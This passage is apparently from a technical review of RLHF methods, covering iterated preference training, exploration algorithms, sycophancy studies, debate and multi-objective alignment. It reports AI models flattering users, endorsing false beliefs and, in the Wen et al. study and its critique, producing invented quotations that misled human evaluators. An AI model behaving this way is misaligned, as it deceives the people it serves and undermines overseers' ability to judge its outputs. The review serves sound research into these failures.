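To test whether fresh data helped beyond adding more data, the team trained two 52-billion-parameter models for helpfulness with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used the same total, split evenly among that dataset, responses that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and responses from the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The test cannot separate the effect of the updated policies from that of the selected responses, but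 it shows that the source of the comparisons mattered when their number was held fixed.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for RL to estimate how much further rounds would add. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is b · d · log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which they had tested.

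Experiments also suggest that repeating the loop brings diminishing returns. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and simulated labels. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each time was safer than continuing from the previous policy, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

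Many studies of repeated training collect no new human judgements. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a preference model trained on public datasets in place of people, because live human feedback is usually too expensive for open-source groups. Without new judgements, it is hard to tell whether repeated training helps by adding information or by making better use of the existing data.

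Zhang and colleagues tested this. They gave ordinary DPO and an iterative version the same initial preference data, labelled by a reward model they treated as ground truth. In the iterative version, they first trained a separate preference model on the data. The policy then generated several responses to each new prompt, the preference model picked the best and worst, and they trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. After three rounds, the iterative version had an average win rate of 72.7%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary DPO.

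The loop used no new judgements, so the improvement must have come from using the old ones better. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of it to the separate preference model, which predicted preferences more accurately than the reward function implied by a DPO policy. This may be partly because the separate model is less flexible. When they randomly flipped the preference labels, a DPO policy could memorise the flipped labels, while the separate model's accuracy stayed at chance.

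They then trained a policy on the original pairs, but used the separate model's predicted probabilities alongside the recorded choices. This offline method reached 68.0%. They call this comparable to iterative DPO, but by this measure the method closed only half the gap. Training on the policy's own responses may account for much of the rest.

Repetition can also make results worse. When the researchers flipped 45% of the labels, leaving them only slightly better than chance, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, while iterative DPO had 19.3% after one round and 11.3% after three. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO. Repeated training seems to work with a fairly unreliable judge. But if the judge is bad enough, each round adds more of its mistakes, and nothing in the loop corrects them without new human judgements.

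### Which comparisons to ask for

New comparisons usually come from sampling two responses from the current policy and asking people which is better. Whether the responses are worth comparing is left to chance. Li, Oh and Li (2025) point out in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that if the policy gives the best response a very low probability, people may never get to judge it.

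A common remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which means treating uncertain options as if they might be good and trying them. For language models, this usually means training the reward model with a bonus meant to raise the scores of unfamiliar responses. But Li and colleagues prove that under the standard KL penalty, a widely used form of this bonus has no effect on the resulting policy. Under several alternatives to the KL penalty, it does the opposite of what is intended and favours responses that the reference model already gives often.

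Another difficulty is that each comparison gives information only about the difference between two responses. Suppose response A is better than B and C, but the system's estimates of how B and C compare with A are very uncertain. An optimistic method may then generate B and C. People compare B with C, which gives no information about how either compares with A, so the uncertainty remains and the method generates them again. Li and Yan prove that some methods can get stuck like this for an exponentially long time. Always comparing with a fixed reference model doesn't fully solve the problem, because if that model is poor, people will nearly always prefer the newer response and their answers will provide little information. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the standard of comparison improves along with the model. Their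 guarantees are for a simplified setting with a limited set of responses and no prompts.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

Google DeepMind took a more direct approach in March 2026. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, estimated how uncertain the reward model was about each possible comparison and asked about the most uncertain one. They started from a version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, with 9 billion parameters and supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, grouped into batches of 64, with one choice between two responses for each prompt. They compared four algorithms:

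| Algorithm | Which model writes the responses | When the models change | Which pair goes to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | After all the choices are in | Two random responses |
| Periodic RLHF | The most recently retrained policy | Every 400 batches, starting afresh with all the choices so far | Two random responses |
| Online RLHF | The current policy | After every batch | Two random responses out of 16 |
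| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | After every batch | The most uncertain pair out of 16 responses |

To estimate uncertainty, the team gave the reward model 100 extra heads. A head is a small network that turns the main model's internal representation of a response into a score. Each head has one part that training adjusts and another that keeps its random starting values, so the heads begin with different scores. As choices come in, the heads' predictions converge for the kinds of comparison that the data cover and stay spread out for other kinds. All the heads share one large model, so together they add well under 5% to its size.

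For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that a person would choose one response over the other, and the algorithm selects the pair with the highest variance across heads.

With four heads instead of 100 and three pairs instead of 120, the calculation for the panicking speaker could look like this:

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first reply wins | Average | Variance |
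|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply or the same reply slightly reworded | 50%, 51%, 49%, 50% | 50% | 0.00005 |
| Warm reply or an irrelevant reply | 95%, 97%, 96%, 96% | 96% | 0.00005 |
| Warm reply or a detailed practice schedule | 20%, 80%, 35%, 65% | 50% | 0.05625 |

The algorithm asks about the practice schedule because the heads' predictions for it differ sharply, so any answer will contradict some of them. The average prediction for the reworded reply is also 50%, but every head predicts about 50% there, so another answer would change little. If the judge chooses the schedule, the head that gave the warm reply an 80% chance receives a much larger correction than the one that gave it 20%.

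An algorithm that picked the pair closest to 50% could have wasted the question on the reworded reply. An algorithm that avoids such waste also has little reason to ask again about a question of values when people are known to be evenly split on it. This saves effort when the aim is to predict the average choice, but it does not help developers find out who disagrees or why.

The paper's selections fit this pattern. For a prompt asking whether a passage about water intake was positive or negative, the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the lowest-variance pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

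### Keeping training from collapsing

In earlier online algorithms, updating the policy after every batch improved performance for a while, but then performance collapsed. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse or delay the collapse by making smaller updates, but either choice limited performance.

Asghari and colleagues avoided the collapse with a small change to the training signal. For a response Y and an alternative Y′, the basic signal is p − ½, where p is the reward model's predicted probability that a person would choose Y. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The new signal is

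p − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive number that the paper calls an "affirmative nudge". If the reward model gives the warm reply a 73% chance of beating the blunt one, the basic signals are +0.23 for the warm reply and −0.23 for the blunt one. With an ε of 0.02, chosen here only for illustration, they become +0.25 and −0.21.

A plausible reason this helps is that making a response less likely does not determine what text becomes more likely instead. When the upward and downward pushes are equally strong, repeated downward pushes may shift probability towards text worse than either response. The nudge makes the upward pushes slightly stronger, which should help keep probability on the kind of text the policy already writes.

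The KL penalty also differs, because it ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent versions rather than to the fixed starting model. It therefore limits how quickly the policy changes more than how far it can eventually move from the starting model. This is easier to justify when new judgements keep arriving, because the reward model can then be updated to cover the new kinds of output the policy produces.

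The team also tried online training without a reward model, but their best version was not competitive. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a separate preference model makes better use of the same choices.

### How far the result goes

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. If this held for human judges, developers could use the same budget to give each comparison about ten times as much of a judge's time, or to have several people judge it.

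Google DeepMind also projected that with a million choices, the new algorithm would match offline training on a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This projection has much less support than the tenfold gain. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the projection extends the offline curve about 5,000 times beyond the data. It also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100% along a particular type of curve.

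Even the tenfold gain comes from simulated choices. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored the two responses, and the simulator drew a winner using the Bradley-Terry formula. The simulated judge's randomness therefore followed the same formula as the algorithm's own reward model. Real judges get tired, apply different standards and change their minds, and they may be least consistent on the unusual pairs that the algorithm tends to select. Using people would also be slow, because collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 means updating the model more than 300 times and waiting for answers each time. Reflection, by contrast, collected its human judgements every two weeks.

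The comparison with periodic training is less informative than the one with offline training. At 64 choices per batch, the periodic algorithm first updated its policy after 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 it was still collecting judgements on the starting model. Asghari and colleagues acknowledge that more frequent retraining would improve the periodic algorithm but use more computing.

The measure of success was the average probability, across 1,000 new prompts, that the simulator would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's. The same simulator supplied the training choices, so if it was biased toward confident or long answers, learning to exploit that bias would have counted as progress. A higher win rate also does not show whether the model became, for example, more honest or fairer.

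The algorithm chooses between responses but not between prompts, which come in random order from a fixed collection. Asghari and colleagues suggest extending the method to choose prompts too. Until someone does, it cannot find moral questions missing from the collection or collect feedback on responses the policy never generates.

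## When human judges are wrong or misled

The methods described so far use people's choices as the standard a model should meet. But people miss errors and like being agreed with, and the effect on a trained model depends on whether their mistakes cancel out.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose the panicking speaker adds that they won't rehearse, because rehearsing makes people present worse. One reply corrects this belief and a second agrees with it. The second reply has other merits, so careful judges would still choose it 45% of the time.

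Now suppose careless judges record the opposite of what they think in one case out of five. The agreeing reply then wins 47% of the time (0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 55%). These random errors narrow the margin, but the correction still wins more often, and collecting more labels makes developers less likely to get the wrong winner by chance.

Suppose instead that the judges pay attention but like agreement slightly too much, so the agreeing reply wins 55% of the time. This error is systematic, so more labels only make the reward model more likely to score the wrong reply higher.

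Training then amplifies the mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% win rate gives the agreeing reply a lead of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. If the model agreed with the speaker 20% of the time before RLHF, the formula for the best possible policy gives these rates afterwards:

| Weight of the KL penalty (β) | Careful judges (45%) | Careless judges (47%) | Judges who like agreement (55%) |
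|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 7% | 65% |
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Real training stops earlier but pushes the model in the same direction. A ten-point shift in the judges' choices can make the difference between a model that nearly always corrects the speaker and one that nearly always agrees.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and they study the case where a model endorses a user's false belief. Light optimisation makes this more common if, among the responses the model already gives, those that agree with the user score higher on average than those that correct the user. It may not become more common even if most judges favour agreement, because a few agreeing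 responses that judges firmly reject can outweigh many that they mildly prefer. The effect is small if the model almost never agreed with the false belief before optimisation.

The researchers tested how often reward models have this bias, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The agreeing responses came from a model instructed to agree, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary users would receive one.

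The same paper derives the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, the penalty is agreement's 0.2-point lead, and subtracting it returns the model to agreeing 20% of the time. Shapira and colleagues did not test this penalty in training. Applying it also requires a reliable way to tell that the model is agreeing and that the user's belief is false, which is much of what the judges were supposed to provide.

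### The taste for agreement in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed evidence that preference data reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The data also rewarded truthfulness.

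In another test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts that each stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared persuasive agreement with two kinds of correction, one bare and one that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, preferred agreement to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose agreement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore come from a failure to recognise the truth, or from a reasonable dislike of curt replies.

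Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning (RL) began, and that RL increased some forms of sycophancy but not others. They therefore did not conclude that human feedback was the only cause of sycophancy.

Later work suggests that the bias depends heavily on who judges and what they judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far responses in three preference datasets validated the user. In Anthropic's data, judges preferred the more validating response in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries to study diverse values.

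The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user was right about a fact. The datasets diverged most on claims that called for correction. For moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less validating response. The datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and judges, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

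People's liking for flattery may not fully explain why models learn to flatter. Even judges who reward agreement only when the user is right can produce a model that agrees too readily. If most users' claims in the data are correct, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and give high scores to responses that agree with a user who is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from written rules or AI models could avoid inheriting annotators' biases, but that depends on the rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour flattery, including supportiveness and empathy, and wrote grading rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained on rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics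 that suppressed them. Rubrics based on randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A developer who writes "be supportive" into a rubric could therefore unintentionally introduce a bias that no human judge had.

### How people rate flattery, and what it does to them

The people in these datasets mostly judged text. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about the judge's own behaviour. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that each of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

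They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions the chatbot endorsed rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. In another experiment, people trusted advice less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

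Training on those ratings would reward the chatbot that left people less willing to make amends. However, the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so they don't show that talking to a sycophantic AI is worse than talking to no AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, with more reassuring results. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning and then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82%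 had predicted that AI advice would drive choices apart.

Extra sycophancy weakened this effect, though it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann think people use the information in the advice and discount the flattery they expect. Discounting flattery may be easier when the advice is about an investment than when it is about a personal conflict.

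People may mark a model down for correcting them more than they mark it up for extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* by Naveed and Fain (2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model, and another 198 got feedback on their emails from one of the versions. In separate truthfulness tests, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

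When people choose directly between AIs, their choices are consistent with a moderate preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

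### Persuasive wrong answers

A judge who wants only the truth can still be misled if an answer takes too long to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes this worse.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators judged outputs from the model before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

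For the reading task, the team tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators had tended to write only two or three simple tests themselves. RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it made the evaluators worse at telling:

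| Task and reward | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Incorrect outputs that evaluators approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as long on the outputs from after RLHF as on those from before, so they had not become lazier. On the reading task, they were also more often completely confident in wrong answers after RLHF. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

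For some time, researchers cited this as evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but a later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, has seriously weakened that claim. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens. They estimate that this left the model without enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran this training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

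The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story made most of the difference. They re-ran only this setting and did not repeat the human study. Prompts in the programming task were also truncated, but only in roughly a third of cases rather than nearly all, and the critics would be surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

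Wen's team defended their design in a reply published with a forum version of the critique. They said truncation is common in training software, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The second point has some force, because real judges do approve things they haven't checked. But the model being trained also lacked the story, so it had little chance to earn its reward by being right. The experiment shows that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when neither it nor its judge can tell what is true, but not how often that happens in competent RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and note that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in deployed products.

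### Helping the judge

If judges fail because checking takes too long, developers can make checking easier. An AI model can write a critique that points out possible errors. Developers can also split a hard judgement into smaller questions that a person can answer reliably. In another method, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

The question about open-access journals shows how a debate could work:

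1. One copy of a model argues for the right answer and another argues for the wrong one, each quoting the passage.
2. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies. The first copy points out that the statistics quoted by the second do not appear in the passage.
3. The judge searches the passage for the disputed quotation. This takes seconds, whereas reading the whole passage carefully could take longer than the three minutes allowed.
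4. The judge picks a winner. If developers are training the debaters, the winner receives the reward.

Debate relies on lies being easier to expose than to defend. This is plausible when a short quotation can settle the dispute, but less so when the argument is long and its flaw is subtle, because the judge may have to go by which debater sounds more convincing.

Critiques have a similar weakness. As in the French Revolution example, an AI judge can choose the right response for the wrong reasons, and a person who relies on its critique may adopt those reasons. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on assisting judges had not specifically tested whether the help works against misleading errors.

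Recent experiments show how hard it is to give human judges help that they use well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI assistance for raters checking whether sentences were factually correct, and focused its analysis on cases where the AI was unsure. Showing raters the AI's full output made them more accurate when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Showing them two contrasting outputs, as in a debate, seemed to reduce this over-reliance, but these raters did not do significantly better than unassisted ones even when the AI was right.

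*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions it had got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. The paper describes this difference as a sign of over-reliance, though the help did not make people measurably less accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. They showed less sign of over-reliance, but on the questions the AI had got right, they scored 25.1 points below those who saw its two answers and roughly eight points below people with no help.

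Splitting a task up worked better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and it must meet a list of legal requirements. People reviewed these requirements one at a time with an AI assistant that was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from the mistakes they accepted. On most requirements, people using the assistant did better than the assistant alone.

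The law had already divided this task into parts that a reviewer could check separately. Much of what people ask a general-purpose model is not already divided this way, and the assistant will not always be better than the judge. Assistance may also create a new kind of systematic error. Judges working alone make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If they all consult the same assistant and trust it too much, they repeat its mistakes, and collecting more labels no longer helps.

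### Errors of fact and differences of value

A good assistant could probably persuade judges that rehearsing helps most speakers. Some judges preferred the agreeing reply only because they mistakenly believed otherwise, and they would then change their minds. Disagreements that look like conflicts of value often contain factual errors like this, which assistance can correct.

Judges who agree on every fact may still weigh honesty and kindness differently, and neither side of a debate can settle that disagreement by showing that the other invented a quotation. The debaters can explain what each reply would sacrifice, which may help the judges understand their own preferences but gives them no reason to reach the same verdict.

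Judges might converge even when a question has no correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between moral and non-moral decisions, or between decisions with a correct answer and those that depended on people's own preferences. Talking to the chatbot also made people more confident in their choices in both objective and subjective tasks. In the objective tasks, their accuracy improved, so the added confidence had some basis. In the subjective ones, as in the dialogues about respect, people may have understood their own values better or simply absorbed the chatbot's. A developer who saw only the rising agreement could mistake the chatbot's influence for better self-understanding.

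Calling a judge's preference an error requires a standard. For a factual claim, the standard is the truth. For interpersonal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues mainly used the verdict of a Reddit community, which they acknowledge may reflect the norms of a particular population. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader put claims grounded in faith or moral frameworks in a separate category, because evidence could not show them to be true or false.

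The wording of the question also affects which preference developers record. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people compared a model's original responses to personal questions with responses from a version trained further with DPO. They favoured the originals when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the DPO version more often, though not significantly more than half the time. Better-informed judges could answer both questions more reliably, but developers would still have to decide which answer to train on.

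## Training towards several values at once

A judge who chooses between an honest reply and a kind one also decides how much each quality should count, but an ordinary preference pair records only which reply the judge chose. Developers can instead ask people about honesty and kindness separately, score each one, and choose openly how to combine the scores. Someone still has to make the trade-off, but others can see and change it.

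### Separate scores or one reward

Scoring each value separately gives every response a reward vector, a list with one score per value. One reply to the panicking speaker might get 0.9 for kindness and 0.3 for honesty, and another 0.4 and 0.8. Someone has to decide how the values compare before either reply can be called better, and training requires that decision because it has to make one of the two more likely. Scalarisation turns the vector into a single number, most simply with a weighted sum. With 60% of the weight on kindness and the rest on honesty, the replies score 0.66 and 0.56. With 40% on kindness, they score 0.54 and 0.64, so the order reverses.

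Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue for scoring each value separately. A single reward fixes the trade-off between values before training starts, so developers have to retrain the system if people's priorities change. Multi-objective reinforcement learning can instead produce a set of policies, each suited to a different trade-off, so people can choose among them when they use the system. Developers can also combine separate scores using rules other than a weighted sum, which may come closer to what people want.

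The argument for a single reward is that a model must ultimately give one reply. Any consistent way of choosing between reward vectors also ranks them, so developers could use that ranking as the reward. A single reward is also easier to work with. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum reduces the problem to ordinary RL, while other rules complicate the algorithms.

Vamplew and colleagues also reduce the vector to one number, using what they call a utility function, so the two sides disagree mostly about when to do it. Doing it late has at least one clear advantage. If a model's total score rises during training, the separate scores show whether it became kinder by becoming less honest.

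The main obstacle is the number of values. Most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only with two to four objectives, but Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which Vamplew and colleagues use as an example, has ten. If developers set weights in steps of ten percentage points, there are 11 possible weightings for two values, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten.

### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

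Even with only two values, maximizing a weighted sum can fail to select a reasonable compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose that, when asked about dangerous drug doses, policy A answers every question in full, policy B refuses them all, and policy C gives general guidance but leaves out the details.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with equal weights | Sum with 80% on helpfulness | Lower of the two scores |
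|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

All three are Pareto-optimal within this set, because switching from any one to another makes at least one score worse. Together they form the Pareto front.

If w is the weight on helpfulness, A's weighted score is w, B's is 1 − w, and C's is always 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weighting selects C, although many people would probably prefer it to the other two. The rule "maximise the lower of the two scores" does select C.

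Randomising changes the result, because a policy that behaves like A or B with equal probability on each question averages 0.5 on both values and so beats C on both. Such a policy is possible, since language models already choose their responses with some randomness. But each person who asks a question gets either the dangerous details or a refusal, so the lower of the two scores is 0 for every response, compared with 0.45 for C.

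Developers who maximise the lower score will therefore choose the coin toss if they apply that rule to the model's average scores, and C if they apply it to each response. The average may be good enough for some values. For example, a model that is funny in half its replies is reasonably funny. But the average is a poor standard for safety, because refusing one person does not undo the harm of giving another person the details.

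Vamplew and colleagues note that a rule of this kind should apply to an agent's total reward for each value, not to the reward at each step. In a long conversation, a model can then be mainly kind in one message and mainly honest in the next, and still do well on both.

### Minimum thresholds

Developers can also set a minimum for one value and maximise another. If harmlessness must be at least 0.4, policy A fails, and developers would choose C over B because it is more helpful. Safe RLHF, published by Dai, Pan and colleagues in 2024, was an early version of this idea for language models. They collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, then trained the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harm below a limit.

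Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, developed a version, MOPO, that learns directly from preference pairs without reward models. Each pair has a separate winner for each value. Developers pick a primary value, such as helpfulness, and MOPO maximises it subject to a minimum for every other value. With one secondary value, the best policy has the form

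π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((p(y) + λ · q(y)) / τ)

Here p(y) is the chance that response y beats a typical alternative on the primary value, q(y) is the same chance for the secondary value, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Training adjusts λ, the weight on the secondary value. If the policy falls short of the minimum, λ rises, which makes responses that do well on the secondary value more likely.

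The estimates of q come from a limited number of pairs, so a policy may seem to meet a minimum that it actually misses. To account for this, MOPO reweights the data, within limits, to get the lowest plausible estimate of the secondary value, and requires the policy to meet the minimum on that estimate.

The exponential contains a weighted sum, so MOPO's main advantage is that developers can state a minimum and let training find the weight. MOPO still has the problem with policy C, because its minimums apply to averages. If average harmlessness has to be at least 0.45, a policy that answers in full 55% of the time and refuses 45% of the time meets the minimum, and its helpfulness of 0.55 is higher than C's. In one experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues set limits on response length and report that the mean length stayed within them.

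Developers rarely know in advance which minimums are achievable, so MOPO regularly resets each one to a set fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. This should stop training from suddenly sacrificing a secondary value, but each minimum then depends on the model's earlier performance rather than on a judgment about how safe the model needs to be.

Agnihotri and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness. They compared MOPO with several methods, including PARM, which steers a model using weights that the user supplies. Publicly available reward models gave the scores:

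| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| RLHF for harmlessness alone | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| Weighted-sum version of DPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training for one value sharply lowered the scores for the others, which is good evidence that these scores conflict. MOPO beat the weighted sum on all three values. It was more helpful and funnier than PARM but less harmless, so choosing between the two again requires a judgement about priorities. MOPO also led in most of the tests with two values. No people judged the responses, so the table can't show whether anyone would have noticed these differences.

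### When improving one value damages another

DPO and RL both change a model in many small steps. At each step, the training software calculates a gradient for each value, which is the direction of parameter change that would improve the model on that value fastest. If two gradients point in very different directions, following their weighted sum can improve the model on one value and make it worse on the other.

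A model with only two adjustable parameters might improve fastest on helpfulness in the direction (1, 0) and on harmlessness in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). If developers put 80% of the weight on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness, the combined step is (0.68, 0.16). Multiplying this step by a value's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results estimates the effect on that value. Helpfulness gains 0.68, but harmlessness loses 0.28 despite its 20% weight.

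*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called RACO, which builds on conflict-averse gradient descent. This 2021 technique searches near the weighted step for the step that most improves whichever value gains least. In the example, it could add a correction towards harmlessness half as long as the original step. The new step would be about (0.47, 0.44), which would improve helpfulness by 0.47 and harmlessness by 0.07.

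The correction can go too far and favour a value the developers cared less about. RACO therefore limits each value's share of the correction to its original weight. For example, if the developers weighted helpfulness at 80% and harmlessness at 20%, but the correction would weight them at 40% and 60%, RACO cuts the 60% to 20%. The correction then favours helpfulness by two to one.

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of summaries. People had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one counted as more concise. The two values conflicted in 60% of the pairs, where people had preferred the longer summary. When the researchers weighted quality and conciseness unequally, competing methods generally improved the value with more weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. The researchers measured improvement using the probabilities that the model gave to 2,000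 held-out pairs, rather than judgements of new summaries.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, as the judge and told it to put harmlessness first. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79%, depending on the model, the weights and the competing method. It won more than half the comparisons in every setting where helpfulness had 80% of the weight. Most of its weaker results came when harmlessness had more weight, probably because the competing methods reduced helpfulness more in exchange for harmlessness, and this judge favored that tradeoff.

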